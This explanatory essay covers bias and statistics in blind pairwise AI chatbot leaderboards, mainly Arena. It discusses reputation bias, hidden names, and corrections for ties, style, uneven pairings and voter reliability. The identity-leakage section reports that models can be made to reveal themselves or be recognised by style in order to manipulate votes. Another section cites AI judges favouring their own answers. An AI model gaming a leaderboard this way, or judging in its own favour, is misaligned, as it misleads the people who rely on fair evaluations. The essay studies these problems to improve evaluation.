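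Voters may also start to value different things as models improve. Once nearly every answer is fluent, for instance, they may care more about correctness. Suppose that two years ago voters preferred an old model to a long-running one in 60% of battles, but today they would find the two equally good. A new model now beats the long-running one in 60% of battles. If the old model has since left the site, a fit to all the votes gives the old and new models the same score, even though today's voters would prefer the new one 60% of the time.

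A change in what voters value mainly distorts comparisons between models from different years. Models at the top of the leaderboard usually compete during the same period, so the same voters judge them. A site could detect such a change by keeping two unchanged models in its battles for several years, with the same prompts throughout, and tracking the win rate between them.

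## Reputation bias and what hiding names prevents

Assigning sides at random keeps any one model from always getting the favoured side. It doesn't remove bias towards a famous name, because the name would appear with its model in every battle. If seeing the name added 0.1 to the logarithm of a model's odds of winning, the model's score would be about 17 points too high, however many people voted. Arena prevents this by hiding the names until after the vote, as long as voters can't work out which model wrote each answer.

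### What counts as reputation bias

Reputation bias is a change in marks caused by knowing who the entrant is. A study of diving, *Relationship between judges’ scores and dive attributes from a video recording*, describes it more loosely, as athletes with better reputations getting higher scores. Fair judging would produce the same pattern, because good athletes usually have good reputations. To detect the bias, researchers need to compare marks for equally good performances by entrants with different reputations, or marks for one performance from judges who know different things about the entrant.

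National favouritism depends on a tie between judge and entrant. A Canadian judge who marks up an unknown Canadian is favouring a compatriot, while one who marks up a Russian because she is famous is showing reputation bias. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, also separates national favouritism from vote trading, in which skating judges agree to support one another's skaters. If a judge scores a compatriot higher than the rest of the panel does for the same performance, Zitzewitz attributes the difference to national bias. If the other judges also score that skater higher than they do when none of the skater's compatriots is on the panel, vote trading is a possible reason.

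A judge may also mark a compatriot higher for innocent reasons, such as sharing the skater's taste or knowing more about what the skater can do. In *Taste or Strategy?*, Liu and Shen (2026) studied competitions in which a draw set the starting order, and found that judges gave compatriots a larger premium when those skaters performed early. Taste and knowledge don't depend on the draw, so at least a fifth of the average premium must have another cause. Liu and Shen think judges add more when they can't yet tell how much their compatriot will need. Their evidence for anything like vote trading became much weaker once they accounted for performance quality.

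Reputation should matter most where officials have the most discretion. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes a study by Salomon and Waguespack, who arranged sports by how much officials' opinions affect the result, from track and field (not at all) to figure skating (almost entirely). Countries and individuals that had long dominated a sport benefited from subjective judging. This fits reputation bias, but a dominant country could also have better coaches in the more subjective sports.

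### The same skaters, known and unknown

In her master's thesis, *The name game*, Findlay (2001) avoided this problem by having different judges mark the same performances. The judges watched the short programs of 14 female figure skaters, each familiar to some judges and unfamiliar to others. Findlay and her supervisor, the psychologist Diane Ste-Marie, published the experiment as an article in 2004.

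On average, skaters placed higher with judges who knew them. The difference was 2.43 times its standard error, which is unlikely to happen by chance. If the test compared each skater's average placement from the two sets of judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a tenth of the measured advantage to nearly twice it. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that being known helps, but the benefit could be trivial or large.

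Judges who knew a skater gave her higher marks for technical merit and artistic impression, and a higher technical base mark, than judges who did not know her. But they identified the elements she performed no better or worse, and their deductions for errors did not differ significantly. Findlay concluded that reputation affects how judges value a performance, not what they notice in it. With only 14 skaters, though, the study could easily have missed a small difference in deductions.

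A judge who knows a skater may also have other ties to her. For example, judges are more likely to recognise skaters from nearby clubs. *Judging on thin ice* (Litman and Stratmann, 2018) examined favouritism based on this kind of group membership, which can be hard for outsiders to see. A cleaner experiment would use skaters whom none of the judges knew and randomly choose which judges read about a skater's past victories before watching her.

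Past performances can also change what judges notice. *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (Tran, 2004) describes an experiment in which Ste-Marie asked 15 gymnastics judges to look for errors in a video. A second video repeated some of the moves with the form reversed, so a move with an error in the first video now had none. Judges were more likely to see an error that wasn't there if the first version had contained one. They did not remember the earlier error, yet the effect was still present a week later. Ste-Marie suggested moving judges between events in competitions that last several days, so that a mistake in qualifying would not count against a gymnast in the final.

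### First-round marks in the second round

Figure skaters perform a short program and then, one to three days later, a longer free skate. *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* (Courty, 2026) found that judges systematically rely on short program scores when they mark the free skate, despite explicit instructions not to.

A simple correlation between the two rounds couldn't establish this, because better skaters tend to do well in both. Courty used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a cut-off. Liu and Shen explain that skaters start the second round in reverse order of their first-round results, either exactly or by a draw within groups based on those results. For example, the top six might skate in the last group. The skaters in sixth and seventh place may be only a tenth of a point apart, so a little luck could have swapped them, but the judges see the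 sixth-placed skater among the leaders and the seventh-placed skater in the group before.

Skaters' ability should rise smoothly with their first-round score, with no jump at the cut-off. If the average second-round mark is clearly higher just above the cut-off than just below it, something that changes at the cut-off must cause the jump, because the difference in ability is too small to explain it. Judges' expectations change there, but the last group also skates later, which may help by itself, and being among the leaders might inspire a skater. Researchers have to rule out these other explanations before they can attribute the whole jump to the judges.

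Courty found that judges' reliance on earlier results distorts the ranking particularly when the signal they get is coarse, possibly because a coarse signal can exaggerate small differences between skaters. Suppose the last group averaged 70 points in the first round and the group before it averaged 60, while the skaters on either side of the cut-off scored 65.1 and 65.0. If a judge knows only the groups and lets the first round count for a fifth of the second-round mark, these two skaters would get marks 2 points apart for identical performances, compared with 0.02 points if the judge gave the same weight to their exact scores.

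Judges may also react to how close a skater's rivals are. Mitsuhashi and Min (2017), in *Interim Rank Biases of Subjective Performance Evaluation in Contests*, analysed skaters who were between second and ninth place after the short program in 60 competitions. They predicted that judges would expect a weaker free skate, and give lower marks, if a skater was far behind the one ranked just above or only slightly ahead of the one ranked just below. Marks were lower in both cases, as predicted.

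Those skaters might really have performed worse, because they had little to gain or felt under pressure. Mitsuhashi and Min therefore also used each skater's marks for jumps, spins and other elements to predict the marks for qualities such as interpretation, and looked at how far the actual marks differed. But a nervous skater can land every jump and still perform with less expression, so this is weaker evidence about the judges than a sudden change at a cut-off.

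### Whether judges should use past results

A judge who considers a skater's record isn't necessarily being irrational. A single performance is a noisy sign of ability, and a judge can miss details of it. Suppose a skater's record suggests an ability of m, with a variance of τ² around that estimate, and today's performance looks to the judge like y, with a noise variance of σ². If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of the skater's ability is

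w × y + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the two variances are equal, w is one half, so the judge should give the record as much weight as the performance. An excellent skater who falls once is probably still excellent. A judge who had a poor view of a jump might also reasonably guess from the skater's record that it was clean.

However, skating judges have to mark the performance, and a skater's final rank already depends on the sum of both rounds. Let x₁ and x₂ be the marks that the two performances deserve. If judges let the first round make up a share k of the second-round mark, the total becomes

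x₁ + (1 − k)x₂ + kx₁ = (1 + k)x₁ + (1 − k)x₂

When k is 0.2, the first round counts one and a half times as much as the second. This can change who wins, as in the invented example below.

| Skater | First round | Second round, as deserved | Deserved total | Second round, as marked | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 70 | 150 | 72 | 152 |
| Y | 70 | 82 | 152 | 79.6 | 149.6 |

Y should win by 2 points but loses by 2.4, because the judges have counted X's better first round twice.

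A panel can also give far too much weight to a skater's record, even when each judge uses a weight that would be sensible for one judge alone. Suppose nine judges each see a performance with independent noise, and each judge's noise has the same variance as the estimate based on the record. One judge alone should give the record a weight of one half. The nine views together contain nine times as much information as the record, so the panel should give it a weight of only one tenth. But if each judge separately gives it half, the panel's average does too, and the error grows as more judges are added.

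Spectators seem to make a related mistake. According to SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, people judge competitors by how a contest unfolded as well as by its result, so they think more highly of a competitor who led early, even though the final score already includes that lead.

If voters could see model names, this kind of double counting could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose voters knew the published scores, and their votes gave a model extra support equal to a fifth of its published lead over a rival. If D is the lead based on the answers alone, the published lead L would settle where L = D + 0.2L, so a real lead of 40 points would appear as 50. The Bradley-Terry fit would treat every vote as new evidence, even though part of each vote came from the leaderboard itself.

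### The same answers under different names

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that because Arena's votes are blind, people can't judge a model by its reputation. It is hard to say how much names would sway human voters, since the experiments that swap model names on the same answers have mostly used AI judges.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post on each of ten topics. The three models then chose the best post on each topic, with no names, the right names or the wrong names attached. Without names, Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. This rose to 60% when those posts were labelled as Claude's and fell to 18.5%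 when they were labelled as Gemini's.

Across the three judges, Claude's name tended to help a post and Gemini's name tended to hurt it. False names changed the share of choices by up to 50 percentage points but changed ratings for qualities such as coherence by no more than 12, so pairwise votes may be especially sensitive to names. Ten topics are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely, and all three judges are 2025 models.

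Names had a much smaller effect in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where eight AI models ranked one another's answers to 200 medical questions. All eight favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden, and showing the names reduced this preference by about 8%. The judges were probably responding to a familiar style, format or way of reasoning, and hiding the names doesn't remove any of these.

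The closest experiment with people compares human and AI authors. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models chose between literary passages without labels, with correct labels, or with the AI's passage falsely credited to a human. Correct labels cut the AI passages' share of choices to 47.8%, significantly less than without labels. The AI models chose the AI's passage 64.1% of the time when it was falsely credited to a human. They still preferred passages labeled as human when the other label read "written by an award-winning AI".

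Labels don't always affect judgments this much. *LLM or Human?* (2026) asked people to assess research abstracts and either told them whether an AI had been involved or left them to guess. Their trust in an abstract did not vary significantly with who they believed had written it, although they associated AI authorship with clear and thorough writing. An "AI" label may also have a different effect from one that names a particular company.

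Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports that Chinese users' trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT is linked to national identity, which resembles a judge's favouritism towards compatriots. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers about digital circuits from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They could see the names and choose which two models to compare, because the researchers wanted brands to have their usual influence. But the study had no blind group, so it couldn't measure that influence. Comparing Arena's blind votes with votes from its named mode wouldn't isolate the effect of names either, because people who pick the models themselves may ask different questions.

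A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to three groups of voters, with the names hidden for one group, correct for another and swapped for the third. Suppose model A's answers beat model B's 60% of the time under the correct names and 50% under swapped names. If answers and names contribute separately to the log-odds of winning, the average of the two log-odds measures the effect of the answers, and half their difference measures the effect of the names. In this example, each effect would add about 35 Elo points to A's lead, and A should win about 55% of the votes when names are hidden. Around 400 votes per group would usually be enough to detect a name effect of this size.

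### How identity leaks into a blind battle

Hiding names doesn't prevent reputation bias if a model reveals its own. Some voters ask the models who they are, and a model may also mention its name unprompted. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a collaboration with Arena's developers, found that asking a model directly revealed its family in more than 90% of attempts, though usually not its exact version. Arena filters out votes from conversations in which a model's name appears.

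*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also reports that Arena discards battles in which models reveal their identities. Its researchers asked hidden models to identify themselves, to record which models Arena was testing, and found 35 private models on the leaderboard for questions about images. A code name therefore doesn't always keep an unreleased model's maker secret.

The filter can slightly lower a model's score. Suppose a model names itself in 2% of its battles and would win 80% of those, compared with 55% of all its battles. Discarding those battles lowers its win rate to 54.5% and its score by 3 or 4 points. That is probably better than counting votes from people who know which model they are voting for, but the loss will vary between models.

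Filtering out names doesn't remove style, which can also identify a model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation*, simple classifiers that counted how often each word appeared in an answer could tell a given model from the others with about 95% accuracy, and answer length alone did better than chance. The recognition program that Zhao, Rush and Goyal built was about as successful. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, but recent ones seem to be recognisable too. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Zatuchin, 2026) reports that a single response can identify the AI system that wrote it. Zatuchin has a commercial interest in the subject through a company that sells measurements of how AI systems present brands.

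A classifier with 95% accuracy in these tests would be less reliable at identifying the target model in a live battle, because the test sets contained as many answers from the target as from all the other models combined. If a hundred models were equally likely to appear, a classifier that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of answer would attribute 5.9% of all answers to the target, and only 16% of those would actually come from it. The researchers had also trained a separate classifier for each prompt on sample answers to it, which someone who wants to cheat can do but a person with an ordinary question can't.

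There is much less evidence on how well people recognise models by reading their answers. Regular voters get some practice because they see the names after every vote, but most people vote too rarely to learn much this way. People who use one chatbot every day may know its style well. If voters recognised a model in a fifth of its battles, and recognition gave it a 35-point advantage in those battles, the model would gain about 7 points overall. This is much less than it would gain if names were shown, but enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

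A voter who chooses an answer because they think they know who wrote it is showing reputation bias. A voter who likes short, dry answers may also keep choosing the same company's models without knowing it, but that is a real preference. The recorded votes look the same in both cases.

Arena's handling of unreleased models could help to isolate the effect of voters recognizing a model. According to Arena, when a model that collected votes under an anonymous label is released, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Voters are blind to the model's name both before and after the release, but only the later voters can have used it elsewhere under its real name. If its win rate against the same opponents rises after the release, recognition is a likely cause, provided that the model hasn't changed and the mix of voters and prompts has stayed about the same.

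## Correcting scores for bias and for unreliable voters

Randomizing which side each answer appears on and hiding the model names limit bias before anyone votes. A site can also correct for some faults in the votes afterwards by changing the formula it fits to them. To do this, it must record details besides the winner, such as which answer was on the left, how long each answer was, or who cast the vote.

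### A term for the side of the screen

In 1977 the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added an order term to the Bradley-Terry model. If model i is on the left and model j on the right,

log-odds that i beats j = θi − θj + β

where β is the advantage of being on the left. The fit sets β so that the expected number of wins on the left equals the actual number.

The site has to know which side each model was on, and it should show each pair both ways round. Suppose A always appeared to the left of B and C, and B always to the left of C. If the log-odds were 0.5 for A against B, 0.5 for B against C and 0.8 for A against C, a fit could still estimate β as 0.2, because that is the only value for which the first two gaps in strength (0.3 each) add up to the third (0.6). But this assumes that the gaps add up exactly. If they don't, the estimate of side bias will be wrong.

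When items are randomly assigned to sides, the term for side bias barely affects the ranking. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a balanced set of comparisons on many features. Giving each feature its own side bias, instead of one shared by all, moved the typical score by 1% of the spread between scores.

The term does restore the size of the gaps. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving it out multiplies small gaps by about 1 − D², even when each model appears equally often on the left and right. D is the left answer's share of wins minus the right answer's share when the two models are equally good. A 55:45 split makes D 0.1 and shrinks the gaps by 1%, while a 90:10 split makes D 0.8 and shrinks them by 64%.

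A single β can't describe voters with opposite habits. If half of them favour the answer on the left with a β of 2 and the other half favour the one on the right just as strongly, the site-wide β is zero, but small score gaps still shrink to 42% of their true size.

Arena uses two terms of this kind for the chats it converts into battles. One is a side term that applies only to those chats, and the other corrects for an advantage Arena found for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. If a model is better at continuing its own family's work, the second term removes some real quality along with the bias.

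### Giving ties their own probability

Arena's convention of counting a tie as half a win needs no new formula, but it makes a model's lead depend on how often people press the tie button. Rao and Kupper proposed an alternative in 1967. They assumed that a voter declares a tie whenever the difference they perceive is smaller than some threshold h. With d = θi − θj,

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − h)))

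P(j wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + h))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In Davidson's model of 1970, the chances of a win, a tie and a loss for i are in the proportions exp(d/2) : ν : exp(−d/2), where a larger ν means more ties. The odds of a win against a loss are then exp(d) however many ties there are.

Suppose voters who choose an answer prefer A to B 60% of the time. The table shows A's lead in points under each method.

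| Share of ties | Tie as half a win | Rao and Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 10% | 63 | 64 | 70 |
| 30% | 49 | 54 | 70 |

The best way to handle ties depends on why voters declare them. If the two models are often equally good, A's advantage over all battles really is smaller, and the half-win convention reflects this. If voters have just become harder to please, Davidson's model gives the more stable score.

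Davidson's model also has an advantage when a site mixes battles with and without a tie button, as Arena does. If undecided voters skip in Arena's converted chats, the 60:40 preference gives A a 70-point lead in those chats, but under the half-win convention it gives A only a 49-point lead in ordinary battles where 30% of votes are ties. A strong model could therefore score slightly higher under that convention if more of its battles were in converted chats.

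One tie parameter for the whole site may be too simple, since two models that write alike probably tie more often. Later versions for chatbots let the parameter vary between pairs. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) lets ties and the order effect depend on how strong the competitors are. None of these statistical models can detect an undecided voter who picks a side at random, because that vote isn't recorded as a tie.

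### Adjusting for length and formatting

In August 2024 Arena introduced what it calls style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds differences in style to the log-odds:

log-odds that i beats j = θi − θj + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is that feature's effect on votes. The first version used length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For length, z starts as the difference between the answers' token counts divided by their sum (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so it starts at 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and at 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

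The estimate of γ comes mostly from variation among each model's own answers. If A beats B more often on prompts where A's answer is unusually long, the coefficient for length is positive. Suppose A leads B by 100 points, A's answers are on average 1.5 standard deviations longer, and γ is 0.2 per standard deviation. Length then accounts for 0.3 of the log-odds, or 52 points, so A's adjusted lead is 48 points. This estimates how A would do against B if their answers were equally long.

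Style control greatly changed the rankings of some well-known models. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found even larger changes in rank on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Across 137,113 battles between 116 models, adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. When they also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 models moved by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

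It is much harder to tell which feature matters. When headers were tested alone, answers with one standard deviation more of them had 22% higher odds of winning, but this fell to 9% once the fit included bold text, lists, emoji and code blocks. Answers with many headers tend to have a lot of other formatting too, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes effects of the others. In the full model, bold text (11% higher odds, or about 18 points) and varied vocabulary (17%, or about 27 points) had the most stable effects.

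Even a precise coefficient may not measure the effect of style. A model that is strong on a topic may produce answers that are both longer and better, and the fit will then attribute some of its wins to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomised trials, which could, for example, show people the same content with and without bold text.

People also disagree about whether a site should remove the effect of style. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, support treating it as a bias. When they asked people to rate deliberately flawed answers, those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. But headings can help readers find what they need, and a long answer may be long because it is complete. If adjustment removed mostly bias, the adjusted ranking should match tests of ability better than the raw one does.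 Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one matched better.

They recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings, which seems right because each is useful to different people. A company that will reformat every answer in its house style should care more about the adjusted score, while someone choosing a chatbot to read every day may prefer the raw one.

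Adjusting for bias can also make results less accurate when there is no bias to remove. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a simulation with an unbiased judge in which a model with bias terms found 79% of the truly best items, compared with 86% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Coefficients from one setting also may not suit another. Arena's search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in chat.

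### Reweighting uneven pairs

Two models' scores can change with how often a site pairs them, even if all win rates stay the same. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. With 100 battles per pair, the fit puts A 47 points ahead of B. If A and B meet 1,000 times instead, while the other pairs still meet 100 times and all win rates stay at 60%, A's lead grows to 67 points because the fit now matches the win rate between A and B more closely.

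Arena counteracts this by giving each battle between models i and j a weight proportional to 1/nij, where nij is the number of battles between them, so every pair has the same total influence. In the example, this brings A's lead back to 47 points. To calculate the weights, the site needs only the number of battles for each pair.

If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, both fits would give nearly the same strengths with enough votes, and the weights would only add noise. Suppose a model has 900 battles against one opponent and 100 against another. Giving the two opponents equal influence leaves about as much information as 360 evenly weighted battles, so the confidence interval becomes about two thirds wider. Arena also found that its intervals widened when it introduced an improved version of the weights in July 2025.

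Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) found in *Ranking Unraveled* that weighting made a negligible difference to their results on 244,978 early Arena battles, with over 30,000 for some models and fewer than 1,000 for others. So the correction may often be small.

Arena states that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. This can hold only if every pair meets at least sometimes, because a pair with no battles has no votes to weight. In the earlier example, where A met only a weak model and B met only a strong one, no set of weights would have made it possible to estimate how A would do against B.

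### Giving each voter a reliability

The corrections so far treat all voters alike. Wine researchers have tried to describe each judge separately. Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, examined bias, discrimination and variation. A simple way to express the three is

score = a + b × quality + noise

where a is the judge's bias towards high or low scores, b is how strongly the judge responds to differences in quality, and the standard deviation s of the noise is the judge's variation.

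If the same judge votes between two wines instead of scoring them, a cancels out. With normally distributed noise, the chance of choosing the better wine depends only on b/s and the difference in quality. A judge who responds weakly but steadily can therefore produce the same pattern of votes as one who responds strongly but erratically. An organiser could tell these two judges apart from their scores but not from their votes.

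Examiners often use a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, to correct for strict markers. It subtracts the task's difficulty and the marker's severity from the candidate's ability before calculating the odds of a higher mark. In a pairwise vote, severity also cancels out, because the same judge's severity is subtracted from both models' abilities.

For votes, that leaves one number per voter. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, multiply the difference in strength by the voter's ability γ:

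P(voter k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γk(θi − θj)))

A voter with a γ of 0 votes at random and has no influence on the scores. Doubling every strength and halving every γ gives the same probabilities, so the fit needs a fixed scale. It also needs a fixed direction, because reversing the ranking and flipping the sign of every γ fits the votes equally well. *am-ELO* makes the γ values add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most people vote sensibly. Without this rule, three of five runs produced the ranking in one direction and two in the other.

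Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, gives each voter a flip rate instead. On close pairs, a flip rate of 0.2 has the same effect as a γ of 0.6. On a pair 800 points apart, the voter with the flip rate chooses the weaker model 21% of the time, compared with 6% for the voter with a γ of 0.6. Flip rates therefore better describe people who press the wrong button or click without reading, while γ better describes people who miss subtle differences but notice large ones.

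To see how the weights work, suppose three people share a 60:40 preference for A over B and each vote in 100 battles. One votes carefully, one flips 20% of their votes, and one votes at random.

| Voter | Flip rate | Votes for A | Votes for B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 60 | 40 | 1 |
| Makes slips | 0.2 | 56 | 44 | 0.6 |
| Random | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

With equal weights, A gets 166 of 300 votes, a lead of 37 points. When the preference is fairly even, the best weight for a voter is about 1 − 2ε, where ε is their flip rate. The three voters here get weights of 1, 0.6 and 0, so A's margins of 20, 12 and 0 votes add up to 20 + 0.6 × 12 = 27.2. Flips had already shrunk the second voter's margin to 0.6 of its true size, so the divisor is 100 × (1² + 0.6²) = 136. This gives a margin of 20%, which is the original 60:40 preference and a lead of 70 points.

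Ignoring differences between voters can also make confidence intervals misleading. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated judges with different values of γ. The intervals from ordinary Bradley-Terry contained the true scores less than 95% of the time, and even less often as the number of votes grew. Intervals from a fit with a γ for each judge contained the true scores close to 95% of the time.

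### What voter weights can get wrong

The three flip rates in the example were known in advance. A real site has to infer them from the votes, and most people cast too few. *am-ELO* tested its method on 33,000 Arena conversations from 13,000 internet addresses, but kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes. Among these, estimating a separate ability for each voter improved predictions slightly, from 0.750 to 0.758 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

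Even 50 votes give little information about one voter, and one or two votes give almost none. If the models in each battle are 200 points apart, the 95% confidence interval after 50 votes for a typical voter with a γ of 1 runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. If they are 50 points apart, it runs from about −0.9 to 2.9, so the site couldn't tell a good voter from a random one.

Researchers can keep such estimates from becoming extreme by starting with an assumption about the typical voter. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) starts with an average reliability of 0.83, which counts as much as 12 earlier observations. If a voter's first two votes were both known to be mistakes, the estimate would fall only to 0.71. This is sensible, but it gives nearly all occasional voters nearly the same weight, as they would have without the correction.

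A low γ may also reflect a bias toward one side rather than poor judgment. Liu, Liu and colleagues found an AI judge that chose the first answer more than 99% of the time when they showed it the same pairs in both orders. A fit without terms for side bias ranked it 17th of 18 judges for sensitivity. That judge was useless in practice, but others had a weaker bias and could still tell good answers from bad. When the fit included a side term for each judge, the estimated sensitivity of Llama-4-Scout rose from 0.36 to 0.67. In another dataset, the same correction put GPT-4 ahead of Claude v1, in agreement with human votes. An AI judge can cast the thousands of votes that make it possible to estimate its own side term, but a person who casts only two votes gives too little data.

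The more serious problem is that γ measures agreement with the overall ranking. Suppose the fit puts two models 200 points apart. A typical voter prefers the higher one 76% of the time. Someone who prefers it 30% of the time gets a γ of −0.74, and their vote for a model then counts as evidence against it. This is useful if the person is trying to sabotage the ranking, but someone who sincerely prefers long answers on a site where most people like short ones could get the same γ.

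Suppose 80% of voters prefer model S to model L in 70% of battles, and the other 20% prefer S in only 30%. With equal weights, S wins 62% of the votes and leads by 85 points. If the site drops the minority's votes or reverses them, S wins 70% and leads by 147. The ranking then no longer reflects the minority's preferences, even though they voted carefully.

*am-ELO* suggests warning or excluding voters with low or negative abilities. In simulations, its method for identifying bad voters scored 90% to 95% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The test was fairly easy because the simulated "random" voters never repeated the original verdict. Half of the decisive votes became ties and the other half went to the opposite model. A person who clicks at random agrees with the original about half the time and is harder to spot. The simulation also did not add a group of careful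 voters with unusual tastes.

Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It describes these votes as arbitrary rather than based on the quality of the answers. The filter may also remove votes from some careful voters who disagree with the ranking, depending on which patterns count as anomalous. Flagging people who always choose the left answer is much less likely to do this than flagging people who disagree with the ranking.

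### Planned repeat votes

Showing voters some of their earlier battles again would distinguish carelessness from dissent. Ben would choose the long answer both times and keep his full weight, while a random voter would repeat only half of their verdicts. If the site swapped the sides in half of the repeats, someone who always clicks left would repeat every verdict when the sides stayed the same and reverse every one when they changed.

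The number of repeats a site needs follows from the earlier formula, in which a flip rate ε of 0.20 means that people repeat 68% of their votes. Near that point, a change of 0.02 in ε changes the repeat rate by 0.024, so the site must measure the repeat rate to within 2.4 percentage points. For a 95% confidence interval, that takes

n = 1.96² × 0.68 × 0.32 / 0.024² ≈ 1,450

repeated battles, each from a different voter. If each voter judged ten repeats and their results had a correlation of 0.1, the total would rise to about 2,760 repeats from 276 people. This is a tiny number for a site with tens of millions of votes.

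Measuring one person's flip rate with the same precision would take 1,450 repeats. If 17 of a person's 25 repeat votes matched their first votes, their flip rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. Planned repeats are therefore better for measuring groups of voters, such as new and regular voters, or kinds of prompt, such as coding and casual chat, than for measuring individuals.

The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to slip on every pair, but the earlier mixture of coin tosses on 64% of pairs and no mistakes on the rest gives the same repeat rate. Having each person vote four times on the same pair would help distinguish the two explanations. Voters who slip equally often on every pair would split two against two on 15% of pairs, compared with 24% under the mixture. Three votes would not be enough, because both explanations predict that all three match 52% of the time.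 People might recognise a battle by the fourth time, so the site would need to leave long gaps between repeats.

Once the site knows the flip rate for a group of battles, it can recover the preference p from the recorded win rate w:

p = (w − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If the flip rate is the same everywhere, the correction widens the gaps between models and their confidence intervals but normally doesn't change the order. It can change the order when flip rates differ between prompts, as in the earlier example, where a 40% flip rate on coding put A behind B. If people voted twice on the same coding comparisons, their two verdicts would match only 52% of the time. The formula would then correct A's recorded 54% on coding to 70%, which returns A to first place.

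Corrections this large need much better data. When the flip rate is 40%, measuring it to within 2 points takes about 15,000 repeat votes, because the share of repeat votes that match the original barely changes as votes approach coin tosses. Dividing by 1 − 2ε also multiplies the random error in A's coding win rate by five.

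## How far chance alone can move a model's rank

Even if Arena removed every bias from its votes, its scores would still contain some chance error, because each model has a limited number of votes. An error of five points doesn't change the rank of a model that leads by 50, but it can when scores are close. The ten best models on Arena's text leaderboard are now within 26 points of one another, and further down the table several models often share a score.

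IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's leaderboards from a Chinese technology site, gives these standings for 16 to 22 November 2026:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
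| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,503 ± 5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

Arena (2026) has slightly newer scores, from an update covering 9.2 million text votes and 427 models. Neon and Muse Wonder are tied there at 1,512, and all ten scores are within a point of those in the table.

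### What a seven-point lead is worth

Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon means that it should win 51.0% of their battles. Suppose Arena wanted to confirm the lead using only battles between these two. The number of decisive votes it would need is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the true win rate. The 1.96 comes from requiring the 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of meeting that requirement if the lead is real. The 0.25 is the variance of a coin toss. For Carbon and Argon, n is about 19,000.

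| Score gap | Win rate | Direct battles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 19,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of battles needed to confirm it. To confirm the two-point gap between 8th and 10th place this way, Arena would need nearly three times as many battles as Opus 4.6 has had against all its opponents combined.

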